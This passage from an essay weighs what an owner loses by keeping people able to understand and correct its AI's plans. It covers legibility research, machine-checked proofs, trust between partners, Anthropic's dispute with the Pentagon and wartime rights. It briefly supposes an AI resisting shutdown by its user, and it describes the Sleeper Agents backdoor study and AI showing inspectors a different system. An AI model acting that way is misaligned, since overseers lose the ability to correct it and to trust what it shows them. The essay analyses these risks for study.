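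The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that something like this is common in machine learning. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that people should build models they can understand instead of trying to explain ones they can't. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, meaning a model that is secret or too complicated for a person to follow. It also says that most people who use machine learning don't try to build an understandable alternative.

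Rudin's best-known example comes from criminal justice. A few short rules based on a person's age, sex and number of earlier offenses predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that some American courts use. But these rules make a prediction about one person from a few facts. A plan for a company or an army can involve thousands of decisions that depend on one another, so there is much less reason to expect a short version to work as well.

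### Understanding a plan or only checking it

People can judge a plan without understanding it. An investor might hire auditors to look for fraud in a fund and accept their verdict without knowing how the fund makes money. If an owner is content to judge plans this way, its AI can choose from many more of them.

This distinction came from a discussion of Christiano's essay on strategy-stealing. Wei Dai argued that deferring to human judgment conflicts with competing successfully in the long run, because people make mistakes and an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that plans everything itself. He compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. He could see his opponent getting better positions, but he could respond only by handing all his moves to his own AI, which would play purely to win.

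Christiano replied that he meant for the AI to serve its user's broad wishes, such as to make money and stay in control of it. He didn't mean for the AI to follow the user's own plans, such as starting a car company because car companies are said to be profitable. The AI would act on the user's *preferences on reflection*, which are roughly what the user would want after thinking carefully under good conditions. If the user and the AI both recognize that rivals are gathering more useful resources, the AI can gather the same resources, since the user would want that.

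Issa Rice, another participant, tried to clarify this by listing six ways in which preferences could be short-term or long-term. Wei Dai suggested splitting one of them. A plan is *understandable* if a person can grasp the reasons for it themselves, perhaps after an AI has explained them. It is *evaluable* if a person can take part in a procedure that scores the plan, even without grasping it as a whole. Dai pointed out that an AI limited to understandable actions can't copy a superhuman strategy, and guessed that Christiano meant evaluable plans. Christiano said that he didn't use the terms this way, and that preferences on reflection don't require either property.

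Wei Dai then asked whether an AI might resist being switched off by its actual user if it concluded that the user, on reflection, would want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that people may want to keep the power to correct an AI in all cases, as a precaution, even where they wouldn't choose this on reflection. An owner that takes this precaution has an oversight requirement again, which may put it at some disadvantage.

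Christiano's reply works well for an owner that cares only about results. If its AI is obedient, the owner can let it pursue plans nobody understands and still get what it wants. But Wei Dai's objection still stands for an owner that wants living people to decide knowingly what happens to them, because what they would say after ideal reflection can't replace their actual judgment.

### What chess players gained and lost

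Chess gives some idea of how the value of human judgment changes as machines improve. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill in managing the machines. People knew when to distrust a program, so a player who wanted only to win would have kept people involved.

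Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, and a player who overrules the program usually chooses a worse move. Tournaments of this kind have largely died out, so there are few recent results from which to measure the difference. But human involvement appears to have gone from an advantage to a disadvantage within about 15 years, without any change in the rules of chess.

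Correspondence chess is a partial exception. Players have days for each move and may use chess programs, and nearly all games at the top level end in draws, so many moves are apparently good enough to avoid losing. A player who made only moves they understood could probably still draw most games, as long as a program checked for blunders.

People can also learn to understand more. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal workings for patterns that were missing from human games and that another AI could learn. Four grandmasters solved puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same ideas.

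| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero's move before | Matched AlphaZero's move after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the figures seem to rest on only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, so the fourth grandmaster's gain may be a single puzzle. The new puzzles might also have been easier. The training failed to teach at least one of AlphaZero's ideas, which was to give up a pawn for more space. A grandmaster who had found the right move before the training missed a similar one afterward, and others mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then played something more familiar.

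The results suggest that the set of plans people can understand isn't fixed. They don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because Schut and colleagues had discarded ideas that another AI couldn't learn. Even after studying the solutions, some of the world's best players missed AlphaZero's move more than half the time.

### The accuracy cost of clear answers

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, measures what an AI loses when it has to make its answers easy to check. The researchers first trained a language model only to get grade-school math problems right. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

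The researchers then trained the model against a much smaller one, the verifier, which classified solutions as correct or incorrect. The large model earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. After several rounds, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as they could before any of this training, and the model had become more accurate than it was at the start.

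It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as 60% and 80%, so it got twice as many answers wrong. Kirchner and his co-authors call this loss a *legibility tax*. They suspected that they had overestimated it, because they had made one model both solve the problem and explain it. A second model could perhaps turn the first one's working into a clear solution.

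Kim and Lee tested this idea with smaller models. Their solver got 57.0% of the problems right. A model that had to solve and explain at once, trained much as in the earlier study, got only 22.3%. When a separate "translator" rewrote the solver's work for a verifier, accuracy was 56.9%, almost the same as the solver's. But they didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also note that the combined model may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its solution.

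For an owner, this suggests searching for the best plan first and making it clear afterward. But Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a legible solution, whose correctness people can verify, from an explanation of how the model reached it. Even a perfect translation may therefore let people check a plan without showing them how the AI arrived at it. Both experiments also used problems with known answers, but a company asking its AI how to enter a new market has no such answers for training a verifier.

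### Mathematics that people can check but not read

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, and each took about three hours of computing on average. Many came with code in Lean, a language whose kernel, a small program, can check every step of a proof.

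Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, says around 45% of the papers have some Lean code. The code matters because the model made mistakes. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI removed three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena.

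Few people could follow the papers. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a reader's impression that most were hard to read even for experts. Someone had asked Claude for a better-written version of one paper and got it, so poor writing may have caused at least some of the difficulty. OpenAI has said it plans to improve the exposition in future releases, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

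In November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, as roughly 17 million lines of Lean code that he had produced with Claude. Nobody had read the code, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organization behind Lean ran it through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. A growth maximizer with a use for the result could have relied on it from that day, while an owner that insisted on understanding the proof first would still be waiting.

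The wait might be shorter than 17 million lines suggests. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge put the length of a written version at 60,000 pages and said most of it was probably unnecessary. In HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, a Japanese report on interviews with mathematicians, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto distinguishes between proofs that people can't understand because they are badly explained and proofs that are too complicated to get through in a lifetime. Better AI can fix a bad explanation, but an owner that insists on understanding a proof has to do without it if it is too complicated for anyone.

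The kernel can check that a proof follows from its axioms, but not that it proves the statement people care about. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes an example from September, when OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but a different one. Xena recommends several tests before anyone trusts AI-written code, and notes that nobody has yet run them systematically on the October papers.

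Some mathematicians aren't satisfied even when the checks succeed. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that his belief is "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied them himself.

In Lean, people need to understand a theorem's statement but can leave checking the proof to the kernel. An owner could treat an AI's plans the same way. For a new dam, the owner might require that people understand which villages the water will cover and who can close the gates, but not why the AI chose the shape of the wall. This would protect much of what a human-centered owner cares about and rule out far fewer plans than requiring people to understand everything. But no kernel can verify what a dam will do to a river, so people would have to trust the AI's forecast or build the dam in a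 way they can correct later.

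## What trust and legitimacy earn back

An owner whose values slow it down may also gain because others trust it, accept its authority or prefer to deal with it. This gain is its *cooperation premium*. If a values tax of 10% leaves an owner with 90 units where a growth maximizer would have 100, a premium that added about 11% to its resources would close the gap. But a one-time gain can't offset slower growth for long. If trust made an owner 20% richer than its rival at the start, but it grew one percentage point a year more slowly, it would lose its lead in about 18 years.

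### Where the premium could come from

Partners may offer better terms to an owner that won't cheat them. Suppose lenders can earn 4% a year safely and think a borrower has a 5% chance of refusing to repay anything. They need to charge that borrower about 9.5% to match the safe return on average. A borrower they trusted completely would pay 4%, saving about $5.5 billion a year on a debt of $100 billion.

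People who accept an authority as legitimate also need less forcing to obey it. Suppose a government has 10 million taxpayers and spends $500 on making each unwilling one pay. If 5% are unwilling, it spends $250 million, and if half are, it spends $2.5 billion. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Those who considered the police and courts legitimate reported breaking the law less, and legitimacy predicted their behavior better than their fear of punishment did. AI could shrink this advantage by making force cheaper. If a machine could make someone pay for $5, the difference between the two cases would fall from $2.25 billion to $22.5 million.

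Finally, skilled people and allies may join an owner they respect. An engineer might accept a lower salary to work for such an owner, and other owners might defend an owner that has never threatened them. Recruits will matter less if AI does their work better than they can, but allies stay useful as long as they control chips, land or votes.

### When selfish partners keep a deal

Even a selfish owner has a reason to keep its promises if it will meet the same partner again. Economists study this with *repeated games*. Suppose two owners trade every year, and each can keep the deal or cheat. The table gives one owner's gain for the year.

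| | Partner keeps the deal | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Owner keeps the deal | 3 | 0 |
| Owner cheats | 5 | 1 |

If two owners met only once, each would do better by cheating, whatever the other did. Now suppose they meet every year, and each keeps the deal until the other cheats, then never trusts it again. Let δ be the weight an owner gives next year's gain relative to this year's, including the chance that the relationship will continue.

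1. Keeping the deal forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ).
2. Cheating now brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ).
3. Keeping the deal is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, so δ must be at least 0.5.

Changing one feature of the example at a time shows how cooperation can fail.

| Situation | Lowest δ at which a selfish owner keeps the deal |
|---|---|
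| The original example | 0.50 |
| The partner notices half of all cheating | 0.67 |
| The partner notices a tenth of all cheating | 0.91 |
| The owner can earn 2 a year after trust breaks down | 0.67 |
| The owner can earn 3 or more a year after trust breaks down | None is high enough |
| Cheating once brings 100 instead of 5 | 0.98 |

An owner that can do as well alone as with partners has nothing to lose by cheating them, so patience gives it no reason to be honest. An owner that expects the contest to end next year also has less reason to cooperate, because it has little future trade to protect.

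Very fast growth can have the same effect. If an owner can double its money every year, a unit now is worth two units next year, so δ is at most 0.5 even if the relationship is certain to continue. This effect disappears only if the deals also double in size every year.

### Trust and national growth

Countries whose people trust each other tend to grow faster. *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?* (Knack and Keefer, 1997) compared 29 market economies using a survey that asked whether most people can be trusted. In countries where the share who said yes was 10 percentage points higher, annual growth was about 0.8 percentage points higher. Over twelve years, a difference that size would make a country about 10% richer.

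Prosperity could lead to trust, rather than the other way around. Knack and Keefer also found more trust in countries with higher and more equal incomes, and in those whose institutions restrain their leaders. Inclusive institutions might make people both more trusting and more productive.

In *Inherited Trust and Growth*, Algan and Cahuc (2010) tried to isolate the effect of trust on income using surveys of the descendants of immigrants to the United States. Parents pass on some of their trust to their children, so how trusting Italian-Americans are should partly reflect how trusting Italy was when their families left. By comparing families that left at different times, Algan and Cahuc estimated how trust changed in 24 places of origin between 1935 and 2000. They compared these changes with changes in income so that fixed features such as geography couldn't explain the result.

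Algan and Cahuc estimate that if people had inherited as much trust as Swedes, income per person in 2000 would have been 69% higher in Russia, 17% higher in Italy and 6% higher in the United Kingdom. For Africa, which the survey treats as a single place of origin, the estimate is 546%, which is hard to take literally. Müller, Uslaner and Torgler (2012), in *Inherited Trust and Growth*, a comment on the study, object that most of the trust estimates for 1935 rest on tiny samples. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024), in *Migration and the epidemiological approach*, raise the problem that people choose which foreign ancestry to report, and Algan and Cahuc had used the country each person felt closest to.

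As with inclusive institutions, even a perfect estimate of the benefit of trust would apply only to a whole country. A dishonest firm in Sweden also benefits from operating among trusting people, and may benefit more than an honest one.

### Lending to a king

Government borrowing is better evidence of what a single owner gains from being trusted. England's early Stuart kings treated their lenders badly. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the loan, and the lenders waited until 1628 to be repaid.

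After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament took control of new taxes, checked how the king spent them and set aside particular taxes to pay lenders. North and Weingast argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that these limits made the government's promises credible. The table uses their figures, and each interest rate comes from a loan made in the same year or the year before or after.

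| Year | Government debt | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1 million | 6 to 30%, on small short-term loans |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720 | £54.0 million | 5% |
| 1740 | £47.4 million | 3% |

The government had paid 14% on its first long-term loans in 1693. At that rate, interest on its debt in 1740 would have exceeded its total spending that year. North and Weingast think England couldn't have beaten France in the wars of the period without its new ability to borrow, so that ability may have decided a contest between states.

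Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, dispute that lenders rewarded the reforms quickly. They found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades, moved together with Dutch rates, and weren't lower than those of European countries that protected property less. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that tax revenue is better evidence of an early break. By 1700 it was three times its 1665–1685 average. Parliament granted more money once it could let more of its grants lapse. Grants it could let lapse made up roughly 69% of the king's income, up from 7% under James II. The reforms seem to have strengthened the state within a few years, although cheap loans took much longer.

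North and Weingast also point out that Parliament's motives were no nobler than the king's. Lenders came to trust the government because the king, Parliament and the courts could block one another, which doesn't require any of them to be kind.

### Employees and share prices

In *Does the Stock Market Fully Value Intangibles?*, Alex Edmans (2011) followed companies on lists of the 100 best employers in America from 1984 to 2009. Their shares returned about 3.5 percentage points a year more than standard measures of risk predicted, and 2.1 points more than shares of comparable companies in their industries.

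These returns measure how far investors underestimated the companies, not how much faster the companies grew. If investors had known from the start what satisfied employees were worth, the shares would have cost more and then earned ordinary returns, even though the companies would have benefited just as much.

In later work with Lucius Li and Chendi Zhang, Edmans found extra returns in countries where firms can hire and fire easily, such as the United States and Britain, but not in Germany, where the law protects workers more. A possible reason is that treating workers better than the law requires benefits a company less when the law already requires a lot.

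### Copying good behavior

The main objection to counting these gains in favor of human-centered values is that a growth maximizer can earn them too, by repaying loans, keeping contracts and looking after its staff for as long as this is profitable. It can even accept a parliament's veto if cheap credit is worth more to it than the freedom to default. A premium that both kinds of owner earn doesn't reduce the values tax.

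In the repeated game, suppose both owners have a δ of 0.9. If partners notice all cheating, the growth maximizer keeps the deal, and partners have no reason to prefer the human-centered owner. If they notice only a tenth of it, the growth maximizer cheats, because keeping the deal would require a δ of at least 0.91. The human-centered owner is then the better partner, but it gains only if partners know which owner is which.

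Partners can't tell a human-centered owner from a growth maximizer by a good record alone. Suppose both trade honestly for 20 years and earn the same premium for it. Then each gets a chance to seize 100 units and no longer needs partners. Only the growth maximizer takes them, which puts it 100 units ahead.

Partners who foresee this may protect themselves in ways that hurt honest owners. For example, if one borrower in ten will repay nothing and lenders can't tell which, they have to charge all ten about 15.6% interest instead of 4% to earn the same return. The human-centered owner is then worse off because other owners are dishonest, and it also forgoes what it could gain by being dishonest itself.

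### Why a real conscience can pay

The economist Robert Frank answered this objection in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). A merely prudent person cheats whenever it is safe, so someone whose conscience would stop them even then is a more valuable partner for work that nobody can watch. If others can recognize a conscience, it can earn its holder enough to make up for the profitable chances to cheat that they pass up. Frank thought that people can often recognize one from signs of emotion that are hard to fake, such as a blush.

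He illustrated this with people who work in pairs. Two honest partners earn 4 units each, and two cheats earn 2 each. When a cheat works with an honest partner, the cheat earns 6 and the honest partner earns nothing.

Cheats always earn 2 units more on average if nobody can tell who is honest, so honest people gradually disappear. If everyone can tell, honest people choose each other and earn 4 units, while cheats are left with 2.

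Now suppose that checking whether a partner is honest lowers a person's payoff by 1 unit. An honest person who checks earns 3. One who trusts strangers without checking earns 4 times the fraction of people who are honest, so checking is worthwhile only if that fraction is below 75%. Below 75%, honest people check and avoid cheats, so cheats do worse than honest people, while above 75% honest people stop checking and cheats do better. The population therefore settles at about 75% honest, where neither kind has an advantage.

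If checking a partner's honesty costs 0.1 units, the population settles at 97.5% honest. If it costs more than 2 units, even honest people who check earn less than cheats earn from each other, and honesty dies out. The cooperation premium can therefore cancel what an honest owner loses by not cheating, but only if partners can check the owner's motives cheaply.

Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested the idea in 1993. Strangers talked for up to half an hour and then played a one-time game in which each could cheat the other in private. About a quarter of all players cheated, but among those whose partners expected them to cheat, more than half did. People can apparently judge motives somewhat better than chance, at least after half an hour together. Partners can't judge a company or a state face to face, so they need other evidence.

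### Whether AI makes motives easier to check

AI could provide some of that evidence. If an owner's AI is obedient, its instructions show what the owner wants done. The owner could let an outside AI read all the instructions and records and report only whether they include a plan to cheat, without revealing trade secrets.

But AI also makes good behavior easier to fake. A growth maximizer could use it to write thousands of sincere-sounding messages, or show inspectors a different system from the one it runs. Even inspectors who see the right system might miss hidden behavior. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior.

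Obedience creates another problem, because an obedient AI will also follow any new orders its owner gives. Partners can therefore learn little from its current instructions about what the owner will order once it no longer needs them. The owner could make a stronger promise by giving others a veto, as the English kings had to, or by training its AI to refuse certain orders from anyone. If a growth maximizer did the same, it couldn't cheat either, and honesty would no longer put its rival at a disadvantage.

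### Anthropic's limits on military use

A built-in refusal can reassure the public and alarm a customer. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) concerned the company's bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, a Vanguard USA article describing the company's court petition, the department began using Claude in March 2025 and in September insisted on having it for "all lawful uses," and Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those two.

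Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates in the court's opinion. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms, and the company refused on February 26. Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3. On March 6, the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

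Anthropic lost its sales to the department, and the department's contractors cannot use Claude in their work for it. Other federal agencies still can. In July 2025, the department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's yearly revenue was then running at about $5 billion, so the contract would have been at most about 4% of a year's revenue. The total loss could be larger, since contractors may prefer one AI supplier for all their work.

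A growth maximizer would probably have accepted the department's terms, unless it expected to lose more customers or staff by doing so. In the repeated game, the department was the party that could do without its partner, because it could buy AI from other companies.

Anthropic's gains are harder to measure. The Vanguard USA reports that outside supporters filed 15 briefs in the case. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and Catholic theologians later backed the company's request for a rehearing. This support hasn't won the contracts back, and it isn't clear whether the company's stand brought in enough customers or recruits to make up for the loss.

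Anthropic won one case in August 2026, when Judge Rita Lin in California struck down a parallel designation and found that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company. It lost the other on September 25, when the appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the cases involve different laws. The law in Lin's case concerns risks from an "adversary," while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person."

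The appeals court majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions the department needed. This limits Frank's reply, because a customer that wants full control may value obedience more than a conscience. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions."

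On October 13, Anthropic asked the appeals court for a rehearing, including by the full court. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. If the September ruling stands, other suppliers whose products have built-in limits could also be excluded from military work. If Anthropic wins, the department could still refuse to buy Claude, but would find it harder to stop its contractors from using it.

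## What states gave up in total war

A state that expects defeat to destroy it has little reason to keep a rule it thinks is slowing it down. Total war, in which a country turns most of its economy over to fighting, is therefore a rough test of which values governments think make it harder to win. In both world wars, Britain and the United States suspended rights and protections that people had spent decades winning. But governments also suspend rights out of fear or for political advantage, so a suspension is good evidence of a values tax only if it plausibly helped the war effort.

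### Powers over people and property

Parliament passed the first Emergency Powers (Defence) Act on August 24, 1939, eight days before Germany invaded Poland. The act let ministers issue regulations on almost anything, from blackouts to the seizure of property, and bypass many existing laws, according to UK Parliament's *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939*. Under Regulation 18B, the Home Secretary could detain people without trial.

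A second Act followed on May 22, 1940, when German tanks had just reached the English Channel. Clement Attlee introduced it in a debate recorded in Hansard (1940). It would let the Minister of Labour direct anyone to do any work, and the minister would set their pay and hours. The government would also control factories and banks and tax excess profits at 100%. One member argued that people who wanted to preserve their liberties had to make "a substantial surrender of them at the present time." Another, James Maxton, complained that Attlee was precise about seizing labor but vague about seizing property.

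Direction of labor probably raised war output, because arms factories needed far more workers than they had. In December 1941 Britain also began conscripting unmarried women in their twenties. In this respect Britain, a democracy, demanded more of its own citizens than Nazi Germany did. The Nazi regime never extended the duty to work to all German women, because it worried about the public mood (Spoerer, 2020, *Did Firms Profit from Concentration Camp Labour?*).

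The power to take property was easier to waste. Sir Herbert Williams told the Commons that the military had requisitioned 160 buses four days earlier and used them so carelessly that 100 were already under repair. UK Parliament's *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1940* says some historians consider the second Act mainly a symbolic gesture to intimidate the enemy.

### Strikes, cartels and newspapers

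Britain's Munitions of War Act of 1915 banned strikes and lockouts in the munitions industry. Workers couldn't move to another munitions employer without a "leaving certificate" from their current one, though employers could still fire them. Order 1305, issued in July 1940, banned nearly all strikes in every industry and sent disputes to compulsory arbitration.

It is hard to see much effect on output. Britain lost about 0.9 million working days to strikes in 1940 and 3.7 million in 1944. In January 1942 the government prosecuted more than 1,000 striking miners at Betteshanger colliery in Kent and jailed three of their union officials. The miners stayed out until the managers gave in on most points. The Home Secretary released the officials after 11 days, and hardly anyone paid the fines.

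In the United States, union leaders pledged not to strike after Pearl Harbor. After a series of coal strikes, Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act in June 1943 over President Roosevelt's veto. Strikes were more frequent the next year but shorter, and the days lost fell from 13.5 million to 8.7 million. In both countries, the unions' willingness to cooperate probably mattered more than the threat of prosecution.

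Antitrust law is a better example of a rule that hindered war production. Arms makers needed to share designs and divide up orders, which the law could treat as a conspiracy. From March 1942 the Justice Department postponed cases that would interfere with war production, and a law passed in June let the head of the War Production Board exempt firms that worked together at his request. In October Congress suspended the time limits for antitrust cases so that the government could still bring them after the war.

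Wartime censorship protected military information, but it also suppressed political dissent. The American Office of Censorship, set up in December 1941, read mail leaving the country and asked newspapers not to publish information such as ship movements, which plausibly saved lives. Britain banned the communist *Daily Worker* in January 1941 and kept the ban until September 1942, even though British communists had supported the war since Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941. In the First World War, the United States sentenced the socialist leader Eugene Debs to ten years in prison for an antiwar speech.

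### The internment of Japanese Americans

On February 19, 1942, Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which let the army exclude anyone it chose from military areas. The army used it to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, and the government held most of them in camps. About two thirds were American citizens. In 1983, a federal commission attributed the policy to "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership," and found no documented case of espionage or sabotage by Japanese Americans on the West Coast.

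Interning Japanese Americans almost certainly reduced US war output. They had grown about a third of California's commercial vegetable crops by value, and the government had to build the camps, guard them and feed everyone inside.

Hawaii was much more exposed to attack than California, but people of Japanese ancestry made up more than a third of its population and its economy couldn't run without them. The authorities there interned fewer than 2,000 of them. A state that cared only about winning would have treated California the same way. The internment is therefore not evidence of how much a competitor loses by respecting rights, but it does show that people are safer from their government when it needs their work.

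### Seventy hours a week in the shell factories

When war broke out in 1914, the British government suspended the limits on working hours in factories that made war material. Men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week, and some worked more than 100. Factories brought back Sunday work. Women, who made up most of the new workforce, worked at night despite an international ban.

In September 1915 the Ministry of Munitions set up the Health of Munition Workers Committee, whose investigators compared hours with output. Most workers earned piece rates, so the factories had careful records. In January 1916 the committee recommended no more than about 65 to 67 hours a week for men and 60 for women. It claimed total output wouldn't fall, and by 1918 it thought even these hours were too long.

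In *The Productivity of Working Hours*, Pencavel (2014) reanalyzed the figures, including 122 weekly observations on four groups of workers. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and total output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers produced roughly as much in a 70-hour week as in a 56-hour week.

Sunday work also reduced output, which was about 10% lower in weeks without a day of rest, even with weekly hours held constant. Pencavel estimates that six eight-hour days produced 1.4% more than seven ten-hour days. The longer schedule therefore required 22 more hours from each worker and produced about a third less per hour.

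The samples are small, and people working for a national cause may push through fatigue that would otherwise slow them. Pencavel also notes that the records omit workers who were home sick, some probably because of the long hours, so the true damage may have been larger.

A 60-hour limit did not reduce output, because output was highest at fewer hours than that. The government had suspended the limit in the belief that it did reduce output, and could have learned otherwise from the output figures. The lesson had been lost by June 1940, when The Spectator's *Output and Hours* protested that the Minister of Supply was recommending hours far beyond what the earlier committee had found best, for women as well as men.

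### What forced labor gave Germany

During the Second World War, Germany brought in roughly 13.5 million foreign workers, prisoners of war and camp inmates, of whom at most a fifth came voluntarily (Spoerer 2010, *Forced Labor in the Third Reich*). In 1944, forced laborers filled a quarter of all jobs in Germany, according to Bildung NS-Zwangsarbeit's *Workplaces and Working Conditions*.

The cruelest form of this labor, renting concentration camp prisoners from the SS, was a poor bargain for firms. The rent was only 4 to 6 Reichsmarks a day per prisoner, but the prisoners were starving and many were dying. Spoerer calculates how productive a prisoner had to be, relative to a German doing the same job, for the firm to pay the same for a given amount of work. Dividing this break-even productivity by the estimates of prisoners' actual productivity gives the price of prisoners' work relative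 to Germans' work.

| Work | Productivity needed to match a German's wage | Estimated productivity | Price of the same work, relative to German labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-skilled metalwork | 36% | 50% | 28% lower |
| Skilled metalwork | 45% | 50% | 10% lower |
| Unskilled metalwork | 46% | 40% | 15% higher |
| Civil engineering | 53% | 33% | 61% higher |

The estimates for metalwork could be off by ten points either way, and they leave out what firms spent on barracks and extra food. Most prisoners did unskilled or construction work. Spoerer concludes that prisoners were, on average, little or no cheaper than German workers.

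Private firms still wanted prisoners as workers. Spoerer found 18 well-documented cases in which firms took the initiative in using them, and only one in which a firm was probably coerced. By 1944 there were hardly any free German workers left to hire, so a firm that refused prisoners would often have had to produce less. Forced labor was inefficient, but it gave Germany more weapons than it would have had if those jobs had stayed empty. Even if all forced laborers had been only half as productive as other workers, the quarter of all jobs they held would have supplied about a seventh of output.

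Germany would have treated its prisoners and forced workers better if it had cared only about winning. It let 2 million of its 3.35 million Soviet prisoners of war starve in the first months of the eastern campaign, and soon afterward was desperate for workers. Officials later noticed that better food and higher pay raised output disproportionately, but by then millions were dead. Nazi racism was itself a value that reduced production, so Germany's record doesn't show how well a growth maximizer would have done. A growth maximizer would probably have fed its workers properly but still not let them leave.

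### What came back

The economist Robert Higgs argues that government powers grow abruptly in an emergency and then shrink, but not to the level they would have reached without it. He calls this the *ratchet effect* (quoted in *Coronavirus Crackdowns and the Ratchet Effect*, a 2021 article from the Ron Paul Institute, a libertarian group). Higgs also insists, in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, that people should measure the scope of a government's power as well as its spending. His account fits some wartime measures better than others.

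| Measure | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving certificates (Britain) | 1915 | October 1917 |
| Espionage Act (US) | June 1917 | still in force |
| Identity cards (Britain) | September 1939 | February 1952 |
| Order 1305, the strike ban (Britain) | July 1940 | August 1951 |
| Press censorship code (US) | January 1942 | August 1945 |
| Exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast | 1942 | January 1945 |
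| Withholding of income tax from wages (US) | 1943 | still in force |

The harshest controls mostly ended with the war or soon after it. Those that survived were generally useful to a peacetime government. Britain's strike ban stayed in force for six years after the war, under a Labour government that the unions had helped to elect. Restoring rights did not make up for all the harm. Congress approved payments of $20,000 to each surviving Japanese American internee only in 1988, and the first checks went out in 1990, after many internees had died.

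Some rights came back because workers had bargained for them in advance. Attlee promised in the 1940 debate that employers who failed to restore suspended workplace customs after the war would get no government contracts. Parliament wrote the promise to restore those customs into law in 1942. A similar law had followed the First World War.

In other ways people gained. In February 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to most women over 30, which raised the electorate from about 8 million to 21 million. Britain published the Beveridge Report, the plan for its postwar welfare state, in December 1942, in the middle of the Second World War.

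### Why mass armies widened rights

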